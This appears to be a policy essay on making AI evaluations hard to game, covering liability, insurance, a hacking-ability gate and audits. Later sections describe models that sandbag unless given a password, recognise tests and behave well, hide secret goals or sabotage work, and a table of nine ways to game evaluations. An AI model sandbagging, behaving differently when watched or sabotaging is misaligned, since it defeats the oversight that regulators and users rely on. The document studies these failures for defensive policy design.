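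Skilled evaluators are also too few, and demand for them will grow when Illinois begins requiring annual independent audits in 2028. Apollo Research argues that outside organisations can build rare expertise and use it across several developers, but only if outside assessment becomes normal practice. A common pool could pay for training and guarantee several years of work, although new teams should first show that they can find planted faults.

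Until there are enough evaluators, the regulator should assign them first to models with large gains in capability and to those that would barely pass. It should also delay the release of these models until the search for faults is finished. Otherwise a developer could escape scrutiny by releasing models faster than evaluators can test them.

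## Making developers pay for real-world harm

Even well-paid evaluators will miss some faults. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, also covers faults that nobody tested for. A developer that trains its model on leaked questions can raise the model's score, but this doesn't reduce the damage the model does after release. The developer gains little by cheating if the law makes it pay for all of that damage.

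Liability works only if developers reliably pay for the harm they cause. A developer can try to pay less without reducing the harm by hiding evidence, shifting the cost to customers or keeping few assets that a court could seize. Some liability rules withstand these tactics better than others.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. By a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

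Suppose a model could cause a $1 billion accident. The chance is 5% without safeguards, 2% with basic ones and 1% with thorough ones. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars, assuming victims can prove their case and the developer can pay.

| Safeguards | Price | Expected harm | Developer's cost if negligence law requires thorough safeguards | Developer's cost if it requires only basic ones | Developer's cost under strict liability |
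|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Thorough | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 25 |

Thorough safeguards are best for society because their cost and the remaining harm total only $25 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer will choose them if the court knows enough to require them. If the court instead follows an industry custom of basic safeguards, the developer will stop there. Strict liability leads the developer to choose thorough safeguards whatever the court knows. It also discourages releases that do more harm than good. For example, a release with thorough safeguards that is worth $20 million to the developer would be profitable under negligence but not under strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the remaining harm as well.

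Negligence also makes test results relevant to liability, because a developer can offer a passed evaluation as evidence of reasonable care, even if it gamed the evaluation. Under strict liability, passing has no bearing on whether the developer pays.

Punitive damages are added to compensation. American courts usually award them for malicious or reckless conduct, but they can also cover harm that developers would otherwise not pay for. If only 30% of claims succeed, courts can make the developer's average payment equal the harm by setting total damages in those cases at about 3.3 times the harm.

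### Why harm may not lead to payment

Victims first have to prove what caused the harm. Hugging Face announced a break-in five days before OpenAI admitted that its models, acting as agents, were responsible, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). A less candid developer might have left the victim with nobody to sue. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would not require victims of catastrophes to prove negligence or a defect, because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. But victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm.

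Small losses to many people may never reach a court. If a model's bad financial advice costs ten million people $50 each, the damage is $500 million, but no single victim has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. A class action can combine the claims unless the terms of service require individual arbitration. The Future of Life Institute's bill would prohibit that requirement.

When someone misuses a model, the developer can argue that the user caused the harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes a researcher who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Contracts can also limit how much a developer owes. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12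 months.

Long delays weaken deterrence even when victims eventually win. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a $1 billion payment due in ten years like a $386 million payment due today. The executives who approved the release may have left by then, and the company may no longer exist.

### When damages exceed what a firm can pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay everything they legally owe. Under strict liability they take too little care, because they ignore the harm they could not pay for. Suppose the developer in the example above can pay at most $400 million. Moving from basic to thorough safeguards still cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, but this now saves the developer only $4 million in expected payments, less than the $5 million the extra safeguards cost.

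A negligence rule that requires thorough safeguards would still work here, because a developer that meets the standard is not liable. It fails only if the developer cannot pay at least $300 million. Negligence is therefore the better rule when the developer has limited assets, and strict liability when the court has little information.

The gap is far larger for a catastrophe. Suppose one would cause $200 billion in harm, the firm and its insurer can pay $20 billion, and a claim has a 30% chance of success. The expected payment is $6 billion, or 3% of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish between escaping a claim and being unable to pay it, and the two problems need different remedies.

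| | Claims succeed 30% of the time | Claims always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and insurer can pay $20 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| Firm and insurer can pay $200 billion | $60 billion | $200 billion |

Better evidence rules alone would raise the expected payment to 10% of the harm, and unlimited funds alone would raise it to 30%. Without either change, a precaution that reduces the chance of this disaster by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to society but only $60 million to the firm and its insurer.

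Multiplying damages helps only with smaller accidents. If plaintiffs win 30% of the time, a $3 billion accident requires a $10 billion award, which this firm could pay. Once the harm exceeds $6 billion, the required award exceeds $20 billion, which would bankrupt the firm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. It would pay no more for a $400 billion disaster than for a $200 billion one.

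The Future of Life Institute's bill applies strict liability to accidents that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, do $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A large developer could pay for harm near those thresholds, so the bill should deter such accidents well, but it would do much less to deter the worst disasters.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

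In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* combines this with strict liability, because current American law generally requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

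Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $200 billion disaster, and $180 billion of the loss would go unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is $180 million. Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a related small accident that leads to a successful claim. Punitive damages of $1.8 billion for that accident would make the developer's expected payment $180 million. The developer can afford a $1.8 billion award, so the award can influence its decisions in a way that a claim after the disaster can't.

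The method depends on small accidents being more common than large ones. If the chance of a successful claim over a near miss were 0.5% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $36 billion, which this firm could not pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that liability deters only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. A model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would produce no near misses for which its developer could be made to pay.

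Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, which is Goodhart's law again, with near misses as the measure. For example, a developer could block the agent behaviour that led to the last lawsuit without fixing its cause. The court could reduce this incentive by awarding the highest damages for accidents whose frequency rises and falls with the risk of catastrophe, but it would need good evidence about which accidents those are.

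A further objection is that courts cannot estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and would have to rely on experts whose estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs a similar estimate, and charging nothing treats the risk as zero. American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be lawful. If the near miss did $5 million of damage, a punitive award of $1.8 billion would be 360 times the compensation. A legislature might have more room to charge developers for risk through a fee or civil penalty.

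Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would give lawsuits a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until substantial regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. The calculations above support Weil for moderate and frequent harms, but a gate before release is still necessary for rare disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

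### Compulsory insurance

A firm that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it, because the premiums would cover losses that otherwise fall on the victims. A government can require the firm to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such a requirement tends to improve precautions if insurers can observe them, and to weaken them if insurers cannot. The requirement may also keep firms with few assets out of useful activities.

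If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion claim, an insurer has to charge the developer a premium of at least $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk can then save the developer about $5 million a year. But if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard exists, the premium stays the same and the developer has less reason to pay for the safeguard.

Insurers do not yet offer nearly enough cover. Allen cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.15% of the loss in the example. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

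Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has proposed compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power. In the US nuclear system, each operator carries its own insurance and the industry shares a second layer of losses, with the government as backstop. An industry report published in July 2026 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others outlined an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Sharing losses would give developers a reason to monitor one another. But even a $30 billion pool would leave most of a $200 billion loss to the government or the victims.

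Allen objects that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. This also undermines ordinary insurance, which relies on most customers not having an accident at the same time.

### Do insurers measure the risk themselves?

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better reason than a hired auditor to look for faults. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that most insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. More than 60 groups of US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to Allen. One insurer proposed wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The Lloyd's Market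 Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

Some insurers do measure performance. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Before insuring one AI mortgage-screening tool, it ran its own evaluation. Munich Re would have to pay for poor performance later even if the developer had gamed the initial test, so it has good reason to check. This approach suits faults that are frequent and easy to count.

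AIUC relies more on a standard test, offering up to $50 million of cover only if the customer's AI agents pass AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard that outside evaluators test them against every quarter. AIUC's money is at risk, so it should want a demanding standard. But a developer that learned to pass AIUC-1 without becoming safer could still get the insurance, at least until claims revealed the problem.

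Insurers know least about the frontier models that could do the most harm. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Allen cites, concluded that insurers cannot evaluate these models because releases are restricted and public benchmarks are saturated. Past claims offer little help. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the businesses that use AI systems barely appear. Insurers can learn little from such records about catastrophes that have never happened.

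Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study that Allen discusses, Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while imposing shallow security requirements and enforcing them inconsistently. Abraham and Sharkey, also insurance scholars, are more optimistic about AI insurance. They note that existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop. That may happen, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

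A government that requires developers to carry insurance should also give insurers confidential claims data and the right to run secret tests. It should make the insurer pay victims even if the developer lied about its safeguards, and let the insurer recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, victims could go without compensation because the developer deceived its insurer.

### The law in December 2026

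The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

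The directive is still narrow. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company hacked by an AI agent would need another legal basis to sue. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argues that the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps and the case for a new approach.

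American courts are only beginning to apply product liability law to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which concerned a teenager's suicide, the court allowed a product liability claim against the developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. Both cases involve users of the product, and there are few precedents for strangers harmed by an autonomous agent.

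The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but legal experts told Eastland that those laws may not be strong enough. Several proposals in Congress would change them:

- The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.
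- The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). It would sometimes let courts infer a design defect from the harm, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

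As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act's clause would clearly cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server during a harmless task. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a model that follows a criminal's instructions, because the user intended what the model did.

### Should a passed evaluation protect a developer from lawsuits?

Some lawmakers want to reward testing or openness with protection from lawsuits. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, offered developers a liability shield if they disclosed information about training and specifications, as VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reported. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that companies can be fully open about their practices if openness doesn't expose them to legal claims.

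States have considered different levels of legal protection for developers whose AI systems are independently verified. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state license up to five independent verification organisations from July 2027. If one of them verifies an AI system, courts will give that result a defined weight as evidence. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go much further by having courts presume that a verified developer is not liable for harm in the risk category the verifier checked. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a serious misrepresentation to the verifier, or concealment of serious risks discovered later.

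A strong liability shield for developers that pass an evaluation makes a false pass more valuable. Suppose a pass is worth $1 billion after subtracting $300 million in expected damages. If the pass also removes those damages, it is worth $1.3 billion. With a $1 billion penalty and a $20 million cost of gaming, the detection rate needed for deterrence rises from 49% to 56%. Liability's main advantage over testing is that it gives the developer a financial reason to fix faults the test missed, and the shield removes that reason.

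Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as bond issuers did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers would still risk their own money. Fathom, which developed the verification model, funded Allen's report. Allen's reply is also hard to reconcile with evidence from Gujarat, where certification did not keep auditors honest when factories chose and paid them.

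A federal draft from June 2026 would also protect verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. This could make verifiers easier to recruit, but it would weaken a penalty for careless work. If neither the developer nor the verifier has to pay, the victims bear the cost of a bad evaluation.

A legislature should not exempt a developer from paying compensation because its AI system passed an evaluation. In a negligence case, a court could treat the pass as evidence of care, provided that the victim can see the full report and challenge it. Concealed test results should count against the developer. Honest developers would still get some benefit from testing, but a developer that gamed an evaluation could not use the pass as a defence against every claim.

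### Reasons not to look for faults

Liability can discourage a developer from looking for faults if courts hold it responsible only for faults it knew about. Suppose a search costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would cost $5 million to repair. If nobody repairs the fault, the expected harm is $50 million.

Searching for unknown faults and repairing them costs a developer $2.5 million on average. If the developer would never have to pay for a fault it didn't know about, it saves that money by not searching. Under strict liability, not searching costs it $5 million in expected damages, so it has a reason to search. Courts can also treat a failure to search as negligent, but they then have to decide how much searching was reasonable.

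Even under strict liability, records can hurt a company in court. An employee's message warning about a fault may persuade a jury to award punitive damages, and records of near misses would be central evidence under Weil's proposal. The exception in Ohio's bill for concealing risks discovered after verification creates a similar problem, because a developer can avoid it by no longer looking for risks.

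Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, and those who report get limited protection from penalties. Allen recommends a similar voluntary database for AI and mandatory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The mandatory reports would be exempt from public records requests and from discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

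That protection should cover only the report. If it also covered the underlying logs and messages, a developer could put damaging evidence beyond a victim's reach by attaching it to a report. The aviation system also limits its protection by excluding accidents and crimes. An AI developer that promptly reports a near miss could avoid a fine for the mistake but still owe compensation to anyone it harmed.

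Protected reporting does not help when a developer never creates a record, so the law should require developers to keep logs of what their agents do and of the safety tests they run. To make missing logs riskier for a developer than damaging ones, a court could presume that the missing logs would have supported the victim's case, much as the EU directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence.

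## Combining the measures and testing the regime itself

A gate on dangerous hacking ability is a useful worked example because the US government has already designed part of one. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order sets no penalty for staying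 out, although a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts.

Because the benchmark is classified, its questions should stay out of training data, and early access lets the government find a problem before partners start using the model. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and no result stops a release. The regime below keeps the secrecy and early access, makes testing compulsory and sets a consequence for each result.

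### A gate on hacking ability

Suppose the regulator wants to stop the sale of any system that lets an attacker break into a defended company network for less than $10,000 per success. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs, at $400 per run, costs $8,000 per success and falls below that limit. OpenAI's latest models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run with their safeguards off, so leading models might well fail a test based on ability alone. The regime therefore tests ability first, then tests whether the safeguards on capable models stop attackers from using that ability.

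| Step | Who acts | What stops or delays release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the weights, filters, tools and best known set-up before internal use | Developer | An incomplete record |
| 2. Choose evaluators by lottery and pay them from a common pool | Regulator | Refusal of access |
| 3. Test hacking ability without refusals, raising the budget until the score levels off | First evaluator | A cost under $10,000 per success makes step 4 compulsory |
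| 4. Attack the safeguards of the exact product, using unused tasks | Second evaluator | Any method that brings the cost under $10,000 |
| 5. Repeat half the runs and read the logs | Regulator's staff | Missing logs or unexplained differences |
| 6. Read the full reports and decide | Regulator | Any unresolved serious finding |
| 7. Release to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Developer | More misuse than the developer forecast |
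| 8. Test through covert accounts on random days | Regulator | Weaker safeguards than in step 4, which suspend the pass |

A model that fails step 4 could still be useful to people who defend networks. The regulator could let the developer supply it to vetted defenders while the developer repairs the safeguards. The regulator could then test the repaired version on new tasks.

If steps 3 and 4 together take 20 working days and step 5 takes another five, testing lasts five weeks, slightly longer than the executive order's 30 days. Starting the rechecks during step 4 would shorten testing to four weeks.

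### Which attacks each measure stops

The next table compares five measures against nine ways to game an evaluation. "Delays" means the measure makes the attack slower or harder, or exposes it only after release.

| Attack | Fresh secret questions | Full-strength elicitation | Signed version, checked in use | Assigned evaluator, full report | Covert tests after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
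| Training on old questions | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Delays |
| Training for the kind of task | Delays | Misses | Misses | Misses | Delays |
| Picking the best of many versions | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Delays |
| Selling a different version | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Delays |
| Testing with a weak set-up | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Deliberate underperformance by the model | Misses | Delays | Misses | Misses | Misses |
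| Recognising tests and behaving well | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Delays |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Delays |
| Withholding a bad report | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |

These ratings assume each measure works as designed. For instance, a signed version stops a swap only if secure hardware or a cryptographic proof connects it to the answers customers receive. Comparing outputs instead would only delay the swap.

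At most one measure stops any given attack, so a regulator that drops any of the first four measures to save money leaves at least one attack with nothing to stop it before release. Covert tests are a second line of defence against six attacks, though they stop none in advance. Deliberate underperformance is the most worrying attack because only elicitation addresses it. Liability is not in the table because it reduces the reward for all nine attacks without blocking any.

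### Why the layers have to fail independently

Suppose three checks catch 50%, 40% and 30% of gamed models. If they fail independently, all three miss a gamed model 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. Suppose instead that all three rely on the developer's servers, and in 30% of cases the developer uses its control of those servers to defeat every check. The checks work as before in the other 70%, so together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.21, or about 45%, of gamed models.

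| Arrangement | Gamed models missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 21% |
| The same checks with the shared weakness | 45% |
| A fourth check that catches 40% but shares the weakness | 39% |
| A fourth check that catches 40% and does not share it | 27% |

If all the regulator's checks share the weakness, it will miss at least 30% of gamed models no matter how many checks it adds. If a false pass is worth $1 billion and costs $20 million to obtain, the shared weakness raises the penalty needed to deter gaming from about $240 million to about $770 million.

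The 45% figure assumes that the three catch rates were measured where the weakness was absent. If the rates already include cases where the developer defeats the checks, the three checks together miss about 35%. A regulator should therefore find out how an evaluator's success rate was measured before combining it with others.

A model that recognises tests creates the same problem without any help from its developer, because it can behave well in every test that looks artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how hard it is to tell automated audits from real use. In audits for reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the model cheated. More realistic tests reduce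 this shared weakness, but the regulator also needs a check that doesn't depend on realism, such as training the model before a capability test.

A check that is worse on average can still add a lot if it fails on different cases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an AI investigator to find hidden behaviours. Giving the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. It found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without. An evaluator who used only the method with the better average would therefore find excessive deference much less often.

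In the worked example, the regulator could run the ability test on hardware that the developer doesn't control, buy access for the covert tests through unconnected customers, and have people check what AI judges conclude from the logs. Each arrangement has its own weaknesses, but the developer would have to defeat all three separately.

### Exercises with planted faults

Researchers have tried several auditing methods on models with planted faults. The exercise closest to a capability gate comes from AISI, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of three or four people. The first team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give models odd habits, such as overusing double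 negatives, to raise false alarms.

The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average.

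Training on a single correct example of the test task nevertheless restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A capability gate doesn't need that proof, because it can use the score after training regardless of why it improved. Training on other tasks did not work, so the evaluator in step 3 needs a few solved examples of the actual kind of attack.

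Finding a hidden goal is a different problem, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In a game that Marks and others devised in 2025, auditors investigate a model with a secret goal that its makers trained it not to reveal. Human research teams played first, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator later found the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Running many copies and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to finding the goal, which supports giving evaluators access to both. Anthropic used the same game to develop the investigator, so the investigator's success rate may be lower elsewhere.

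The way researchers plant a fault strongly affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each behaviour. Its best tool, which collected the model's continuations of varied pieces of text, raised its success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. With this tool, the rate was above 80% when the model had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared when the model had learned from demonstrations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A regulator that planted only faults learned from written descriptions would greatly overestimate its evaluators' ability to find faults.

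In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing its models. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of transcripts. Evaluators should therefore read the most suspicious transcripts themselves and not rely on average scores.

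All of these faults are artificial. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, so the perfect score shows only that the audit can catch saboteurs without that training. Sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model does for its own reasons. But AISI's first team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not need to write down a plan that the second team could have read. That is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to a fault that arises by accident. AISI's game also used few models and only one team to detect sandbagging, too small a sample to estimate a general detection rate.

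### Testing the whole regime

These exercises test individual evaluators or methods, but a regime can also fail between steps, such as when an evaluator finds a fault and the regulator never reads about it. To test the whole process, the regulator could have an independent laboratory prepare 20 gamed submissions that together cover every attack in the table. One model might have a locked hacking skill, another might have been trained on leaked tasks, and a third might be swapped for a different version after step 4. With the consent of a few developers, the laboratory would submit the models under their names so that evaluators could not recognise the exercise. It would keep dangerous models in a secure environment and end the exercise before public release.

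The results also show whether the layers fail together. In the earlier example, about four of the 20 submissions should get past all three checks if the checks are independent, and about nine if they have the shared weakness. Nine or more would get past three independent checks only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to look for a common cause.

The regulator should not run the exercise itself, since a poor result would embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That body could plant the faults and publish how many the regime caught, keeping the methods secret until it stops using them.

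### Signs that developers are gaming the regime

Between exercises, the regulator can watch for patterns that honest development would not usually produce:

- Scores on public questions rise faster than scores on secret ones, or scores on familiar tasks rise faster than scores on new kinds of task.
- Results cluster just on the passing side of the threshold, as pollution readings did in Gujarat.
- A larger budget or a single worked example raises a model's hacking score much more than it raises its rivals' scores.
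- Safeguards work better for the evaluator's known account than for covert ones.
- Incidents exceed the developer's forecasts again and again.
- Developers replace the registered version shortly before a test, or their logs have gaps at important moments.
- Evaluators almost never fail anyone, while planted faults get through.

Small gaps can be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the gaps are consistently in the same direction. If honest forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that eight independent forecasts are all too low is 1 in 256.

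None of these signs proves gaming. Public and secret questions may differ in difficulty, and a popular new use of a product can cause incidents nobody predicted. A warning sign should therefore lead to a closer examination, and to a penalty only if the examination finds evidence of gaming. The regulator can publish the list of signs but should keep the exact trigger levels secret, or developers may learn to stay just below them.

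### How existing and proposed laws compare

No law in force or under discussion requires all five measures. The table shows where each law or proposal leaves the most room for gaming.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main evaluation duties | Largest opening for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Developers evaluate their most capable models; the voluntary code adds outside evaluators | Weak set-ups where evaluators have little access |
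| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The developer designs and runs its own tests |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The developer designs and runs its own tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Changes between audits |
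| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification, without binding federal safety standards | Lenient verifiers, if developers choose them |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification and approval before release | Lenient verifiers, if developers choose them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and federal safety standards | Models that recognise tests |

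The EU has the strongest rules in force, since the Commission can test a model itself and impose large fines. Their weak point is the code's loose standard of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. An evaluator with the lowest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe cannot train the model, and training was the most effective remedy AISI found for sandbagging.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Their incident reports can reveal a bad forecast, and California's whistleblower protection may help expose hidden results, but neither law requires an outside test before release. Illinois adds an outside auditor, but a developer with four major releases a year could sell several models between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring, and cancelling findings once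 their assumptions no longer hold.

The three federal proposals would come closer to making evaluations binding. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, so they would protect against lenient evaluators only if someone other than the developer chooses the verifier.

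The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the worked example, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, long before most of the bill takes effect. Government evaluators would still need realistic tests and access to the model's internals, since working for the state does not help them spot a model that recognises a test.

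Stan reports that, under the voluntary White House accord, the six companies also agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January. These steps may improve how the companies manage risk, but they include none of the measures in the attack table.

### Cost and smaller developers

The regime in the worked example is expensive. Suppose the evaluators, computing and rechecks cost $4 million per release. That is 0.4% of a pass worth $1 billion, but 20% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 million a year. A four-week delay can also hurt a small company more, since it may have only one product and a few months' cash.

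Secret rules add to the burden on small companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI laboratories are unhappy with the US government's approach. Levi and colleagues advise developers preparing for the classified benchmark to consider whether their staff need security clearances, which large companies are more likely to have already. A regulator should publish its rules, thresholds and procedures, and keep only the test material secret. Standard contract terms would also save small companies from having to negotiate access with each evaluator.

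A company's revenue is a poor guide to its models' hacking ability, so exempting small companies altogether would be simple but risky. A small company could publish the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody could recall the copies. State laws already do much of this exempting. New York's act, for example, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A cheap screening test would be better. Suppose 40 smaller developers each release one model a year and screening costs $50,000 per model. If two models show enough ability to need full testing, the total cost is $10 million, compared with $160 million for fully testing all 40. Because a developer might game the screening test, the regulator could also fully test four of the other 38, chosen at random, which would raise the total to $26 million. A levy based on revenue could fund this, so that small companies would not have to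 pay for their own evaluations.

The government could provide the screening test on a shared platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the US standards agency's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A small developer could use such a service without hiring its own evaluation team. The regulator would need to limit how often each company can submit a model.
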